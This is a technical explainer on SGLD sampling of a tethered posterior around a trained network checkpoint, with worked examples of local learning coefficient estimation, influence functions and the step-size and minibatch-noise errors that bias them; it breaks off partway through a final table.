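# Sampling the posterior around a trained network checkpoint with stochastic-gradient MCMC

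## The posterior around a checkpoint and what its samples are used for

Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms draw random samples from a probability distribution over a neural network's weights, using only a small subset of the training examples at each step. Some statisticians use the samples to average the predictions of many networks. Other researchers use them to study a single trained network. They sample weights close to their trained values, record how the network's errors change, and infer how complex the solution is and which training examples influence it.

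A neural network is a function with a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, written w. The loss ℓ_i(w) measures how badly the network with weights w does on training example i. For a language model, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next word. L_n(w) is the average loss over all n training examples. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Training repeats that step many thousands of times, estimating the gradient each time from a random minibatch of m examples, because a pass over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation. A checkpoint, w*, is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training.

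Training produces one setting of the weights, whereas Bayesian statistics works with a distribution over all possible settings w. This distribution, the posterior, is the product of a prior chosen before seeing the data and the probability of the data given w, rescaled to integrate to one. When the loss is a negative log-probability, the probability of the data given w is exp(-n L_n(w)).

The rescaling constant is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and nobody can compute it for a network of realistic size. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids it by making a long chain of small random moves. The rules for these moves ensure that, in the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to that region's probability. They use only ratios of the density or slopes of its logarithm, so the constant drops out, and averages over the visited points replace integrals.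 The most common sampler in this work, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is close to ordinary training because each move is a minibatch gradient step plus Gaussian noise.

### The tethered posterior

To study one checkpoint, the samples have to stay near it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, arranged this by swapping the prior for a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint. The density they sample, the tethered posterior, is

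p(w) ∝ exp( -nβ L_n(w) - (γ/2) ||w - w*||² )

The first term penalises loss, and the inverse temperature β sets how heavily. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian weighting, and smaller values flatten the distribution, so samples reach higher losses. The density depends on n and β only through their product nβ, which practitioners usually tune as one number. If two settings of the weights are equally far from the checkpoint and their losses differ by 1/(nβ), the density is higher at the lower-loss setting by a factor of e, about 2.7. At nβ = 10,000, that is a loss difference of 0.0001.

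The second term is the tether, which acts like a spring with stiffness γ, the localization strength, and pulls every weight back towards its value in the checkpoint. In a direction where the loss does not change, the tether alone sets the spread, with a standard deviation of 1/√γ. With γ = 1 and 100 million weights, the tether by itself would leave a typical sample about 10,000 away from the checkpoint, so most of the confinement has to come from the loss.

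This distribution is easy to confuse with three others. One is the global posterior, which has no tether to the checkpoint. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026) note that a neural network's global posterior may spread over many separate basins of low loss, so its averages need not describe the basin that training found.

Training noise also produces a cloud of weights around a checkpoint. If ordinary training continues at a constant learning rate, errors in the minibatch gradients keep the weights from settling. The cloud's shape depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the directions in which minibatch gradients differ. Nobody chose a target density for it, although it can look like a posterior sample. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) therefore treats training as a non-equilibrium process, separate from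 the distribution that a sampler targets.

The last is a Gaussian that statisticians often fit to the posterior by matching its curvature to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, at a minimum. This works when the loss curves upwards in every direction, but in neural networks it rarely does. If a network's output depends on two weights a and b only through their product, then doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged, so there is a whole curve of equally good weights. At a minimum on such a curve, the second derivative along the curve is zero, so the determinant of the Hessian is zero and the fitted Gaussian is infinitely wide in that direction. Such a minimum is called degenerate. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) describes the picture of isolated Gaussian peaks as an erroneous simplification for networks. More data does not make the approximation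 valid, because the limiting posterior of a degenerate model is in general not Gaussian (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

### Measuring degeneracy by volume

If curvature cannot describe a degenerate minimum, volume can. Take a ball around a minimum w* of the population loss L(w), which is the average loss over the whole source of data and not just the n examples in hand. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks too, and a theorem of the statistician Sumio Watanabe gives the form:

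V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(r-1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The whole number r, the multiplicity, is 1 in simple cases. A low λ means that a lot of volume remains at tight tolerances, so the minimum is highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as about the number of extra bits of precision needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved.

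The exponent controls how much posterior probability collects around a solution. For n examples at β = 1, the negative logarithm of the mass near w* is roughly n L_n(w*) + λ log n. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC therefore has more posterior mass around it, and the ratio between the two masses grows with n. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used this to shift which of two algorithms small networks learned on a bracket-matching task. They reweighted the training data to raise the LLC of the unwanted algorithm. They note that a link between which solutions have more posterior mass and which ones gradient training finds is a hypothesis, not a theorem.

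Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from samples:

λ̂ = nβ ( average of L_n(w) over samples - L_n(w*) )

The estimate is low if the loss barely rises as the weights move away from the checkpoint. Two examples small enough to work by hand show how the formula behaves.

Let the loss be a quadratic bowl, ½(h₁w₁² + ... + h_d w_d²), with every curvature h_i positive and the checkpoint at zero. The weights with loss below ε fill an ellipsoid with half-widths √(2ε/h_i). Its volume V(ε) is a constant times the product of the half-widths, so V(ε) = cε^(d/2) and the LLC is d/2. The curvatures affect only c.

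The sampled estimate takes one more line. Under the tethered posterior each w_i is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ). Averaging ½h_i w_i², multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ)

A direction much stiffer than the tether contributes ½, which is the correct value. One for which nβh_i = γ contributes ¼, and one much softer than the tether contributes almost nothing. So the estimator in effect counts the directions whose curvature exceeds γ/(nβ). For a network with a long tail of nearly flat directions, the estimate will therefore change with γ and nβ even if the sampler is perfect.

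The loss x²y² is zero along both axes, so its minima form a cross. At the crossing point every second derivative vanishes, so curvature alone would suggest that both directions are free and the effective dimension is zero. At (1, 0), the Hessian has one curved direction and one flat one.

The volume can be worked out exactly. Loss below ε means |xy| < √ε. In the square from -1 to 1 on each axis, that region has area

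V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

The power of ε is ½, so the LLC is ½, and the logarithm means that the multiplicity is 2. The general formula in Watanabe (2012), *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives the same values. For a product of even powers, it reduces to an LLC of one over the largest exponent and a multiplicity equal to the number of variables with that exponent. At ε = 0.0001, the low-loss region of x²y² has area 0.22, compared with 0.0003 for the bowl x² + y².

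A Gaussian fitted at the crossing approximates the posterior very badly. The Hessian is zero there, so only the tether limits the spread, and each coordinate has variance 1/γ. Putting samples from this Gaussian into the LLC formula gives nβ/γ², which is 160,000 at nβ = 10,000 and γ = ¼, instead of the correct ½. The estimate is too high because the Gaussian puts most of its samples in the corners between the arms of the cross, where the loss is high, while the true posterior is concentrated along the arms.

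Samples from the exact tethered posterior do far better, though not perfectly. Cai solved this case in closed form, and in the notation used here the solution is very nearly

λ̂ ≈ ½ - 1 / ( log(16nβ/γ²) - 0.577 )

At the same settings this gives 0.43. Integration by parts shows that the shortfall equals γ/2 times the average of x², so it comes from the tether pulling samples back along the arms. It shrinks so slowly that nβ/γ² would have to reach about 10⁴² to bring the estimate up to 0.49. No sampler can fix this, because the shortfall is a property of the target distribution. In the bowl, by contrast, the error falls in proportion to γ/(nβ).

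Researchers studying real networks mostly compare LLC estimates with each other and put less weight on their absolute size. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, runs with higher learning rates or smaller batches ended with lower estimates, even where the training loss had reached zero and so was the same across runs. Other researchers look for sudden jumps in the estimate during training, which they interpret as the formation of new internal structure.

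### Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions

The LLC is an average over the samples. Two other quantities are covariances over the same samples, and both measure what would change if one training example were given slightly more weight.

Let φ(w) be a measurable property of the network, such as its loss on a test question. Raising the weight of example i from 1 to 1 + h multiplies the density at each w by exp(-βh ℓ_i(w)), which takes probability away from parameter settings where the network does badly on example i. If φ tends to be high in those settings, its average falls. To first order, the change in the average per unit of h is -β times the covariance of φ and ℓ_i. Computing this change requires neither retraining the network nor inverting a Hessian.

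Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, drop the constant and define the Bayesian influence function (BIF) as

BIF(i, φ) = -Cov( ℓ_i(w), φ(w) )

with the covariance taken over the tethered posterior. Classical influence functions pursue the same goal with the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist at a degenerate point, so in practice people add a small constant to its diagonal. Kreer and colleagues show that this damped version is the leading term of the BIF, with γ in the role of the added constant. On Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, the losses on words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle", rose and fell together across the samples.

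A susceptibility differs in one detail. It moves the data distribution towards example i while keeping the total weight fixed, so every other example loses a little:

χ_i(φ) = -Cov( φ(w), ℓ_i(w) - L_n(w) )

An example's susceptibility is therefore its BIF minus the average BIF over the dataset. Papers on susceptibilities often take φ to be the rise in loss when only one component of the network varies, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), which gives one number per component for each word in context. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed these profiles in Pythia-14M for 780,000 words in context and found 510 interpretable clusters, including sentence openers and exponents in formulas. Wang and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 74,508 training pairs of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that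 scores answers by human preference. Retraining with the pairs weighted according to their susceptibilities raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on test items where the worse answer had the more impressive style.

Errors in the samples affect all three quantities. In the quadratic bowl, let s_i be the variance that a chain actually produces in direction i. The LLC estimate is then ½nβ Σ h_i s_i, and the covariance between the losses on two examples is approximately Σ a_i b_i s_i, where a_i and b_i are the slopes of their losses at the checkpoint. If the variance is 20% too large in every direction, all three quantities are inflated by 20% and the ranking of examples doesn't change. If the error differs between directions, too much variance in one direction and too little in another can cancel in the LLC but still leave the covariance for a particular pair of examples badly wrong, or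 even with the wrong sign. An accurate LLC is therefore weaker evidence that susceptibilities and influence functions are accurate than it might seem.

### What the theorem requires and what practitioners do

The LLC estimator relies on a theorem that Watanabe proved for exact posterior averages. The theorem requires a compact (closed and bounded) region of weights and a loss that is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. It also requires a technical condition on how much the loss varies between examples. This condition holds whenever the model can represent the true data source exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

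The inverse temperature β must be β₀/log n for some constant β₀, usually 1. Under these conditions, nβ times the excess loss equals λ plus a random error. For β₀ = 1, the error is of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which is about 6, or 0.6% of λ, when λ = 1,000 and there are a million examples.

Hitchcock and Hoogland state that the local version also requires the checkpoint to be a local minimum of the population loss and at least as degenerate as any nearby point with the same loss.

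Practice departs from this in several places. The most basic difference is that the tether is soft and has no edge, so the region is not compact. A hard wall would match the theorem but is awkward to combine with gradient-based sampling. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the tethered version recovers the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ. Their evidence is empirical and comes mainly from deep linear networks, where the exact answer is known. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of local volume, calls the tether ad hoc.

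With a million examples, setting β = 1/log n gives nβ ≈ 72,000, but practitioners often choose another value by trial. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ keeps the samples more local and lowers the bias, but the chain moves less and the estimate becomes noisier. Too small a value risks letting the chain cross into another basin. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) treats the measured coefficient as dependent on β at any finite n and corrects for this by fitting a curve across several temperatures. For the BIF, there is no theoretical value for nβ. Kreer and colleagues concede that β and γ are part of the quantity's definition and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose them.

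The requirement that the checkpoint be a local minimum is probably the one that fails most often, since many studies measure checkpoints from the middle of training. If the loss near the checkpoint is a plain slope with gradient g, the samples move downhill until the tether to the checkpoint balances the slope, and Cai's calculation gives an estimate of -(nβ)²||g||²/γ. This estimate cannot be an LLC, because a volume exponent cannot be negative.

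Negative estimates occur in real networks. Cai trained five small networks on images of handwritten digits and applied the standard estimator throughout training. The estimate averaged -3,161 after one pass through the data, crossed zero between the eighth and ninth passes, and reached 253 by the fortieth. An alternative estimator is (nβ)² times the variance of the loss, which does not involve the checkpoint's own loss and cannot be negative when the losses are exact. On a pure slope, though, it returns (nβ)²||g||²/γ, which is the standard estimate with the sign flipped. That value would look like a plausible LLC even though it still measures the slope and the tether.

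## Langevin sampling with minibatch gradients (SGLD)

The formulas above assume exact samples from the tethered posterior. To get approximate ones, practitioners simulate a random motion that physicists first used for a particle in a fluid, where a force pulls the particle downhill while collisions with molecules knock it about. With the weights in place of the particle, the motion follows the Langevin equation:

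dw = ½ ∇log p(w) dt + dB

Here p is the density to sample. The term dB is Brownian motion, which over a time t adds independent Gaussian noise of variance t to each weight. For the tethered posterior, ∇log p(w) = -nβ ∇L_n(w) - γ(w - w*).

To see why this motion samples from p, suppose many copies of the network move independently, with their weights already distributed according to p. The drift carries copies towards higher density, and the resulting flow at any point is density times velocity, p × ½∇log p = ½∇p. Brownian motion produces the opposite flow, -½∇p, because more copies wander out of a crowded region than into it. The two flows cancel everywhere, so the distribution stays at p. Under fairly mild conditions, copies that start from a different distribution also approach p. Without the ½ in the drift, they would settle on a density proportional to p².

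### From the equation to the minibatch step

A computer has to move in steps. The simplest scheme holds the gradient constant for a short time ε (now the step size, no longer a loss tolerance) and then recomputes it:

w_{t+1} = w_t + (ε/2) ∇log p(w_t) + √ε η_t

where η_t is a fresh standard Gaussian for each weight. The physicist Giorgio Parisi proposed sampling this way in 1981, and statisticians call it the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. In a single short step the noise usually outweighs the drift, since √ε is much larger than ε. Over 100 steps, though, a steady drift adds up to 100 times its size, while the noise partly cancels itself and grows only tenfold.

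Holding the gradient constant during each step introduces an error. The traditional remedy treats each step as a proposal and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on the density at the start and end of the step. This removes the error but, like computing the exact gradient, requires evaluating the loss on the whole dataset at every step.

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, dropped the accept-or-reject test and estimated the gradient from a minibatch. With a million examples and minibatches of 500, each step costs about 2,000 times less. The estimate is right on average, and its random error adds some extra variance to the samples. Lau and colleagues put the tether to the checkpoint into this update, which in full is

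w_{t+1} = w_t - (ε/2) [ (nβ/m) Σ ∇ℓ_i(w_t) + γ(w_t - w*) ] + √ε η_t

with the sum running over the m examples in the current minibatch.

Without the noise, SGLD would be gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty for moving away from the checkpoint, and the weights would settle near the closest minimum. The noise keeps the weights moving, while the loss gradient and the penalty limit how far they spread.

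For networks of about 10 million weights, Lau and colleagues used a million examples, β = 1/log n, γ = 1 and ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸. With these settings, the loss term is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of about 0.0007. At each step, the noise moves each weight by about 0.00014, and the tether pulls each weight back by one hundred-millionth of its displacement from the checkpoint.

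Some papers write the update with drift h∇log p and noise variance 2h. Their h equals ε/2, so comparing step sizes between papers may require a factor of two.

### Shrinking steps and fixed steps

Welling and Teh let the step size shrink as the chain runs. They required the step sizes to sum to infinity, so that the chain can reach any region from any starting point, and their squares to have a finite sum. The schedule ε_t = a(b + t)^(-κ) satisfies both conditions when ½ < κ ≤ 1.

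They explain why this works by grouping the steps into blocks, each with step sizes that add up to the same small amount ε₀. The injected noise in every block has variance ε₀. The variance from minibatch errors is proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes, which goes to zero in later blocks. A late block therefore behaves like Langevin motion with exact gradients. The error from holding the gradient constant during each step also disappears as the steps shrink.

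They tried the method on a model with two parameters, 100 data points and a posterior with two peaks. They used one data point per minibatch, made 10,000 passes through the data and decreased the step size from 0.01 to 0.0001. The samples closely matched the true posterior.

The drawback is that the chain slows down as the step size shrinks. Welling and Teh weighted each sample by its step size to compensate. They also suggested holding the step size constant once the accept-or-reject test would rarely reject a step.

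Researchers who sample around a checkpoint generally use a fixed step size from the start. Lau and colleagues ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps, with ε between 5 × 10⁻⁷ for their smallest networks and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for their largest. Shrinking the step size would waste most of the computation in chains this short. If it fell as t^(-0.55) from the first step, 50,000 steps would cover only as much simulated time as about 290 steps at the initial size.

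What they give up is exactness in the limit. A chain with a fixed step converges, if it converges at all, to a distribution somewhat different from p, and running it longer does not remove the difference. Nagapetyan, Duncan and colleagues (2017), in *The True Cost of SGLD*, remark that users often ignore this bias. They cite a bound on the mean squared error of an average over T steps, which holds for smooth enough quantities under stringent conditions on the target:

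error² ≤ C₁ε² + C₂/(Tε)

The first term is the bias, and the second is the random error of a finite chain, which grows as ε shrinks because the chain moves less far in a given number of steps. The total error is smallest when ε is proportional to T^(-1/3), but even then, reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps.

### One direction worked exactly

For a quadratic loss, the effect of a fixed step can be calculated exactly. Take one direction in which the loss is ½hu², where u is the displacement from the checkpoint, and suppose the gradients are exact. Loss and tether together pull back with stiffness k = nβh + γ, so the target is a Gaussian with variance 1/k. One step of the sampler is

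u_{t+1} = (1 - εk/2) u_t + √ε η_t

The step multiplies the old variance by (1 - εk/2)², and the noise adds ε. The variance s stops changing when s = (1 - εk/2)² s + ε. Expanding the square gives s(εk - ε²k²/4) = ε, and so

s = (1/k) / (1 - εk/4)

The samples are always too spread out, and the excess depends only on the product εk. If εk is 4 or more, the chain has no stationary variance, because each step moves the weight to the other side of the checkpoint, at least as far away as before, and the noise adds to the distance. Between 2 and 4, the chain is stable but overshoots the checkpoint at every step. Nagapetyan and colleagues, who derive an equivalent formula for a one-parameter Gaussian model, also rule out this range.

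They also show that the average position is correct at any stable step size, even with minibatch gradients. This is little help here, because the LLC, susceptibilities and influence functions all depend on the spread of the samples.

A real network has both stiff and soft directions, and plain SGLD uses one step size for all of them. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, a direction with curvature h = 10 has k ≈ 100,000, and one with h = 0.001 has k = 11. In the soft direction, the main concern is the relaxation time, the number of steps before the chain's position depends little on where it started. Each step multiplies what remains of the starting displacement by 1 - εk/2, so relaxation takes about 2/(εk) steps.

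| Step size ε | εk, stiff direction | Variance relative to target, stiff direction | Relaxation time, soft direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.03 | 182,000 steps |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1.33 | 18,200 steps |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 2 | 9,100 steps |
| 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 | 40 | 4,700 steps |
| 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 | none, the chain diverges | |

At a step size of 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, the displacement in the stiff direction grows by 5% per step, or by a factor of about 10²¹ after 1,000 steps. At 10⁻⁶, the chain samples the stiff direction almost correctly, but 50,000 steps are far too few for the soft direction. The chain starts at the checkpoint, where the displacement is zero, and does not have time to spread out along the soft direction.

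Both errors carry over to the LLC estimate. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the stiff direction contributes 0.67 instead of ½, while a direction in which the chain has not yet spread out contributes too little. Lau and colleagues likewise report from experience that steps that are too small lead to underestimates, and steps that are too large lead to overestimates or chains that blow up. To gauge the error, they compute the probability that the traditional test would accept each step, but they don't reject any steps.

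### Why the convergence proofs do not apply

In the quadratic example, the step size has the same stability limit everywhere. If the curvature keeps growing with distance from the checkpoint, every fixed step size is too large somewhere. Proofs that SGLD converges to its target exclude this case by assumption, but Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that it is the normal case for networks with degenerate minima.

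Their argument starts from what the proofs assume. Many require a global Lipschitz condition: moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient of log p by at most a fixed multiple of that distance, anywhere in weight space. The analysis by Nagapetyan and colleagues is one of these, and it also assumes a target with a single, well-rounded peak. Other proofs require a function V, with values of at least 1 and bounded second derivatives, that satisfies

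||∇V(w)||² + ||∇log p(w)||² ≤ C V(w)

for some constant C. A function with bounded second derivatives grows at most like the square of the distance, so the gradient of log p can grow at most linearly. This includes the 2016 proof by Teh and colleagues, which *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cites for the result that SGLD with shrinking steps almost surely converges. Going back to shrinking steps would therefore not get round the problem.

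A deep linear network multiplies its input by N weight matrices in a row. Each entry of the matrix product is a sum of terms, and each term is a product of N weights, one per layer. Squaring the prediction error doubles the degree, so the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights and its gradient has degree 2N - 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the highest-degree terms cancel with probability zero when the inputs come from a continuous distribution.

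The assumptions can hold for a one-layer network, whose gradient is linear in the weights. With two layers the gradient is cubic, so far from the origin, doubling all the weights typically makes it about eight times as large. The tether's pull grows only linearly, so it cannot offset this growth. The assumptions therefore fail whenever N is above 1, and in this family the networks with N above 1 are exactly the ones with degenerate minima.

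The conclusion is less certain for other architectures, where Hitchcock and Hoogland say only that the assumptions are unlikely to hold. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, grows more slowly than squared error as the outputs get larger. Even so, the gradients of a three-layer linear network with cross-entropy loss would grow quadratically in some directions.

### What is known about divergence

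The sampler may still work when a proof does not apply, but in some cases it provably fails, even with exact gradients. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, Roberts and Tweedie showed in 1996 that the unadjusted Langevin algorithm does not converge for a class of targets whose log-density is a polynomial with degenerate critical points.

The chain can diverge on a target with density proportional to exp(-x⁴/2). Each update moves x to x - εx³ plus noise. If εx² is greater than 2, the update lands further from zero on the other side, where the gradient is larger. At ε = 0.01 this happens beyond |x| ≈ 14.1. Starting from x = 20 and ignoring the noise, the chain goes to -60, then 2,100, then about -93 million.

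A chain near zero is extraordinarily unlikely to get that far out, since the target density at 14.1 is e^(-20,000) times its peak. But Mattingly, Stuart and Higham proved in 2002 that for this target, at any fixed step size, the chain's distance from zero has a positive probability of staying above a bound that doubles with every step.

Smaller steps do not solve this for expected values, as Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009) showed in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*. They divided a fixed stretch of time into N steps and let N grow. Explosions can become exponentially rare as N increases, but the values reached in them grow doubly exponentially, which outweighs the rarity. The expected value of |x| therefore goes to infinity, although it is finite for the true motion.

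Hitchcock and Hoogland's summary of this theorem, that the algorithm diverges if the gradient grows any faster than linearly, is a bit too strong. Hutzenthaler and colleagues consider one-dimensional equations and require growth faster than linear by some power of x, which excludes cases like x log x. Most importantly, they prove that expected values diverge, while a typical path over a fixed stretch of time still converges to the true one.

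The difference between an expected value and a typical path matters a great deal in practice, because people average a finite number of runs instead of computing the expected value. Hutzenthaler and Jentzen (2009), in *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients*, proved that for a large class of one-dimensional equations, the average over N² runs of N steps each converges to the right answer with probability one. For the quartic target with 512 steps, the average of x² at time 1 was 0.4537, compared with a reference value of 0.4529 from a much finer simulation. The explosions that make the expected value infinite are so rare that none occurred in the simulation.

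This explains how a sampler can give sensible results despite a theorem that it diverges, but a chain that stays finite can still be inaccurate. Hutzenthaler and colleagues also simulated an equation from the theory of superconductivity in which the noise grows with x, using 1,000 steps and averaging 100,000 runs at a time. At one noise level, five out of ten averages failed with numerical errors. The other five were all between 0.51 and 0.55, but the correct value was 1.54, so discarding the failures would have left a consistent estimate that was too low by a factor of about three.

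Lau and colleagues removed diverged chains by hand in their image-classifier experiments, though they say these were rare. This practice has some theoretical support. Milstein and Tretyakov proved in 2005 that a scheme converges if it discards every path that leaves a sufficiently large sphere. But their result requires the step size to go to zero, so it gives little information about the error at the step size used in an actual run.

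### Local accuracy and the region a chain covers

Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that local accuracy can be tested even where nobody can prove global convergence. The exact LLC of a deep linear network is known, so one can start a chain at a minimum and compare its estimate with the exact value. They found that SGLD and its relatives can recover the LLC in networks with up to about 100 million weights. None of the convergence theorems explains this result.

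This seems a fair reply for people who only study the neighbourhood of one checkpoint. A chain that would eventually diverge, or never find a distant basin, may still describe that neighbourhood well. The weaker part of the argument is the inference from test cases to real networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that it is difficult to tell whether an SGLD chain has converged without known values to compare against. The paper adds an algorithm that finds the exact learning coefficient for any polynomial in two variables, which gives researchers more kinds of degeneracy to test on, though only in tiny models.

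Hitchcock and Hoogland leave open what determines a chain's "effective support", the region it covers in practice. A convergence proof for a closed and bounded region would not answer this question, because the tether does not confine the chain to such a region.

The one-direction calculation gives part of an answer. For a chain that starts at the checkpoint and takes small steps, the variance after t steps is approximately

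(1/k) (1 - e^(-εkt))

The variance along a direction is close to 1/k if k is large enough for the chain to have reached its stationary distribution in that direction. If k is much smaller, the variance is close to εt, the value for a free random walk, and hardly depends on k.

For a network with 10 million weights, Lau and colleagues used 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸, which gives εt = 0.001. In a perfectly flat direction, the samples therefore spread out by about 0.03. The tether, with γ = 1, would allow a spread of 1, but reaching it would take on the order of 100 million steps. Removing the tether would increase the variance in that direction by only 0.05%. So in flat directions the length of the chain sets the size of the region, and γ has almost no influence. The spread is roughly what a tether with a stiffness of 1,000 would allow.

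This changes which directions contribute to the LLC estimate. Exact samples would include directions with curvature above γ/(nβ), about 0.000014 at these settings, but the actual chain fully includes only those with curvature well above 0.014. The difference hardly matters if nearly every direction either has curvature far above 0.014 or is exactly flat. If many directions lie in between, the estimate will be too low and will keep rising as the chain gets longer. Two studies with the same nβ and γ could then get different results just because one ran longer chains.

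The calculation assumes that each direction is a straight line with constant curvature, which is not true near a degenerate minimum. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies how the chain moves along the whole set of zero-loss weights. The chain drifts from less singular parts of this set towards more singular ones, and this drift becomes arbitrarily strong close to the more singular parts.

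The loss x²y² from earlier shows where the pull comes from. When the chain is on the horizontal arm of the cross, at distance x from the crossing, the loss confines y to a variance of about 1/(2nβx²), which grows as x shrinks. Averaging the x-part of the drift over y gives -1/(2x), whatever the value of nβ. At x = 0.1 and γ = 1, that is 100 times as strong as a tether centred on the crossing. But a chain that starts at x = 0.1 with the settings above will rarely reach the crossing, because it wanders only about 0.03 in 50,000 steps. A chain 100 times as long would usually get there and keep being drawn back.

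## How minibatch noise distorts the samples

Minibatches cause two kinds of error. First, the sampler estimates the gradient from a minibatch at each step, and errors in this estimate move the weights to places where exact gradients would not have taken them. Second, researchers often use minibatches to measure the loss at the points the chain visits, which adds error to the recorded losses but does not change the chain's path. The two errors are easy to confuse because larger minibatches reduce both, but smaller steps reduce only the first.

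### Gradient noise and effective temperature

Take again the single direction with loss ½hu², where loss and tether together pull with stiffness k = nβh + γ. Suppose the slope of the loss varies between training examples with variance σ². The average slope over m random examples then has an error with variance σ²/m. The sampler multiplies this error by εnβ/2, so each step contains unintended noise with variance ε²(nβ)²σ²/(4m) on top of the intended ε. The total is ε(1 + δ), where

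δ = ε(nβ)²σ² / (4m)

The rest of the calculation is the same as for exact gradients, and the stationary variance becomes

s = (1/k) × (1 + δ) / (1 - εk/4)

Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, derived an equivalent formula for a Gaussian model with one parameter. The formula assumes that the gradient error has constant variance along the direction.

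The factor 1 + δ is the effective temperature. If δ were the same in every direction, a chain with small steps would behave as if nβ and γ were both divided by 1 + δ, and raising them would undo the effect. But per-example gradients vary far more along some directions than others, so a network has no single effective temperature.

How δ compares with the discretization error depends on how σ² relates to the curvature h. If the loss is a negative log-probability and the model matches the data source exactly, σ² equals h at the optimum. For example, the loss ½(y - w)² for estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 has curvature 1, and its slope, w - y, also has variance 1. In real networks, the equality holds only roughly.

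When σ² = h and the direction is much stiffer than the tether, δ is about (εk/4) × (nβ/m). Discretization error inflates the variance by about εk/4, so the excess from minibatch noise is nβ/m times as large. This ratio is about 19 for nβ = 300 and m = 16, and about 145 for a million examples with β = 1/log n and m = 500.

A step size that looks safe with exact gradients can therefore be much too large with minibatches. At nβ = 10,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the variance in a direction with curvature 10 is only 3% too large with exact gradients. With minibatches of 100, δ is 2.5 and the variance is 3.6 times the correct value. At the same settings, δ is only 0.00025 in a direction with curvature 0.001.

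The formula is easier to apply when written with an ordinary learning rate. The loss part of an SGLD step is a gradient descent step with learning rate a = εnβ/2, so δ = a·nβσ²/(2m). For their largest networks, Lau and colleagues chose settings equivalent to a ≈ 0.0007. With minibatches of 500 and σ² = 1, this gives δ ≈ 0.05. A learning rate of 0.1, which is common in training, would give δ ≈ 7, and most of the chain's movement would come from minibatch noise.

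Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, studied what happens when this noise dominates. They set β = 1 and made the step size proportional to 1/n, which was standard practice at the time, so δ grows in proportion to n. They proved that the distribution SGLD samples approaches that of plain stochastic gradient descent as n increases. For one-dimensional linear regression, they also proved that the SGLD distribution's distance from the posterior does not shrink to zero, even though the posterior narrows. In a simulated logistic regression with two weights and up to 100,000 examples, the distance between a chain's average position and the optimum shrank in proportion to 1/n for full-gradient chains but levelled off for SGLD and stochastic gradient descent.

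When δ is much larger than 1 and σ² = h, the variance is about εnβ/(4m) in every stiff direction, whatever its curvature. The samples therefore lack the information about the loss landscape that the posterior would provide.

### Errors that cancel in the LLC

In the quadratic bowl, each direction contributes ½nβh_i s_i to the LLC estimate. Putting in the stationary variance gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ [ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ) ] × (1 + δ_i) / (1 - εk_i/4)

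Each direction should contribute ½. The tether makes the first factor smaller than 1, while minibatch noise and discretization make the second larger than 1. When the gradients are very noisy, the sum approaches ε(nβ)²/(8m) times the total curvature. The estimate then measures how sharp the minimum is instead of how many directions are curved.

The errors can cancel because they have opposite signs. Suppose a bowl has 100 stiff directions of curvature 1 and 100 soft ones of curvature 0.01, so its true LLC is 100. Let nβ = 300, γ = 3, m = 16 and σ² = h in each direction, and suppose every chain runs long enough that its starting point no longer affects the samples.

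| Step size ε | Contribution of stiff directions (true value 50) | Contribution of soft directions (true value 50) | LLC estimate (true value 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 50.2 | 25.0 | 75.2 |
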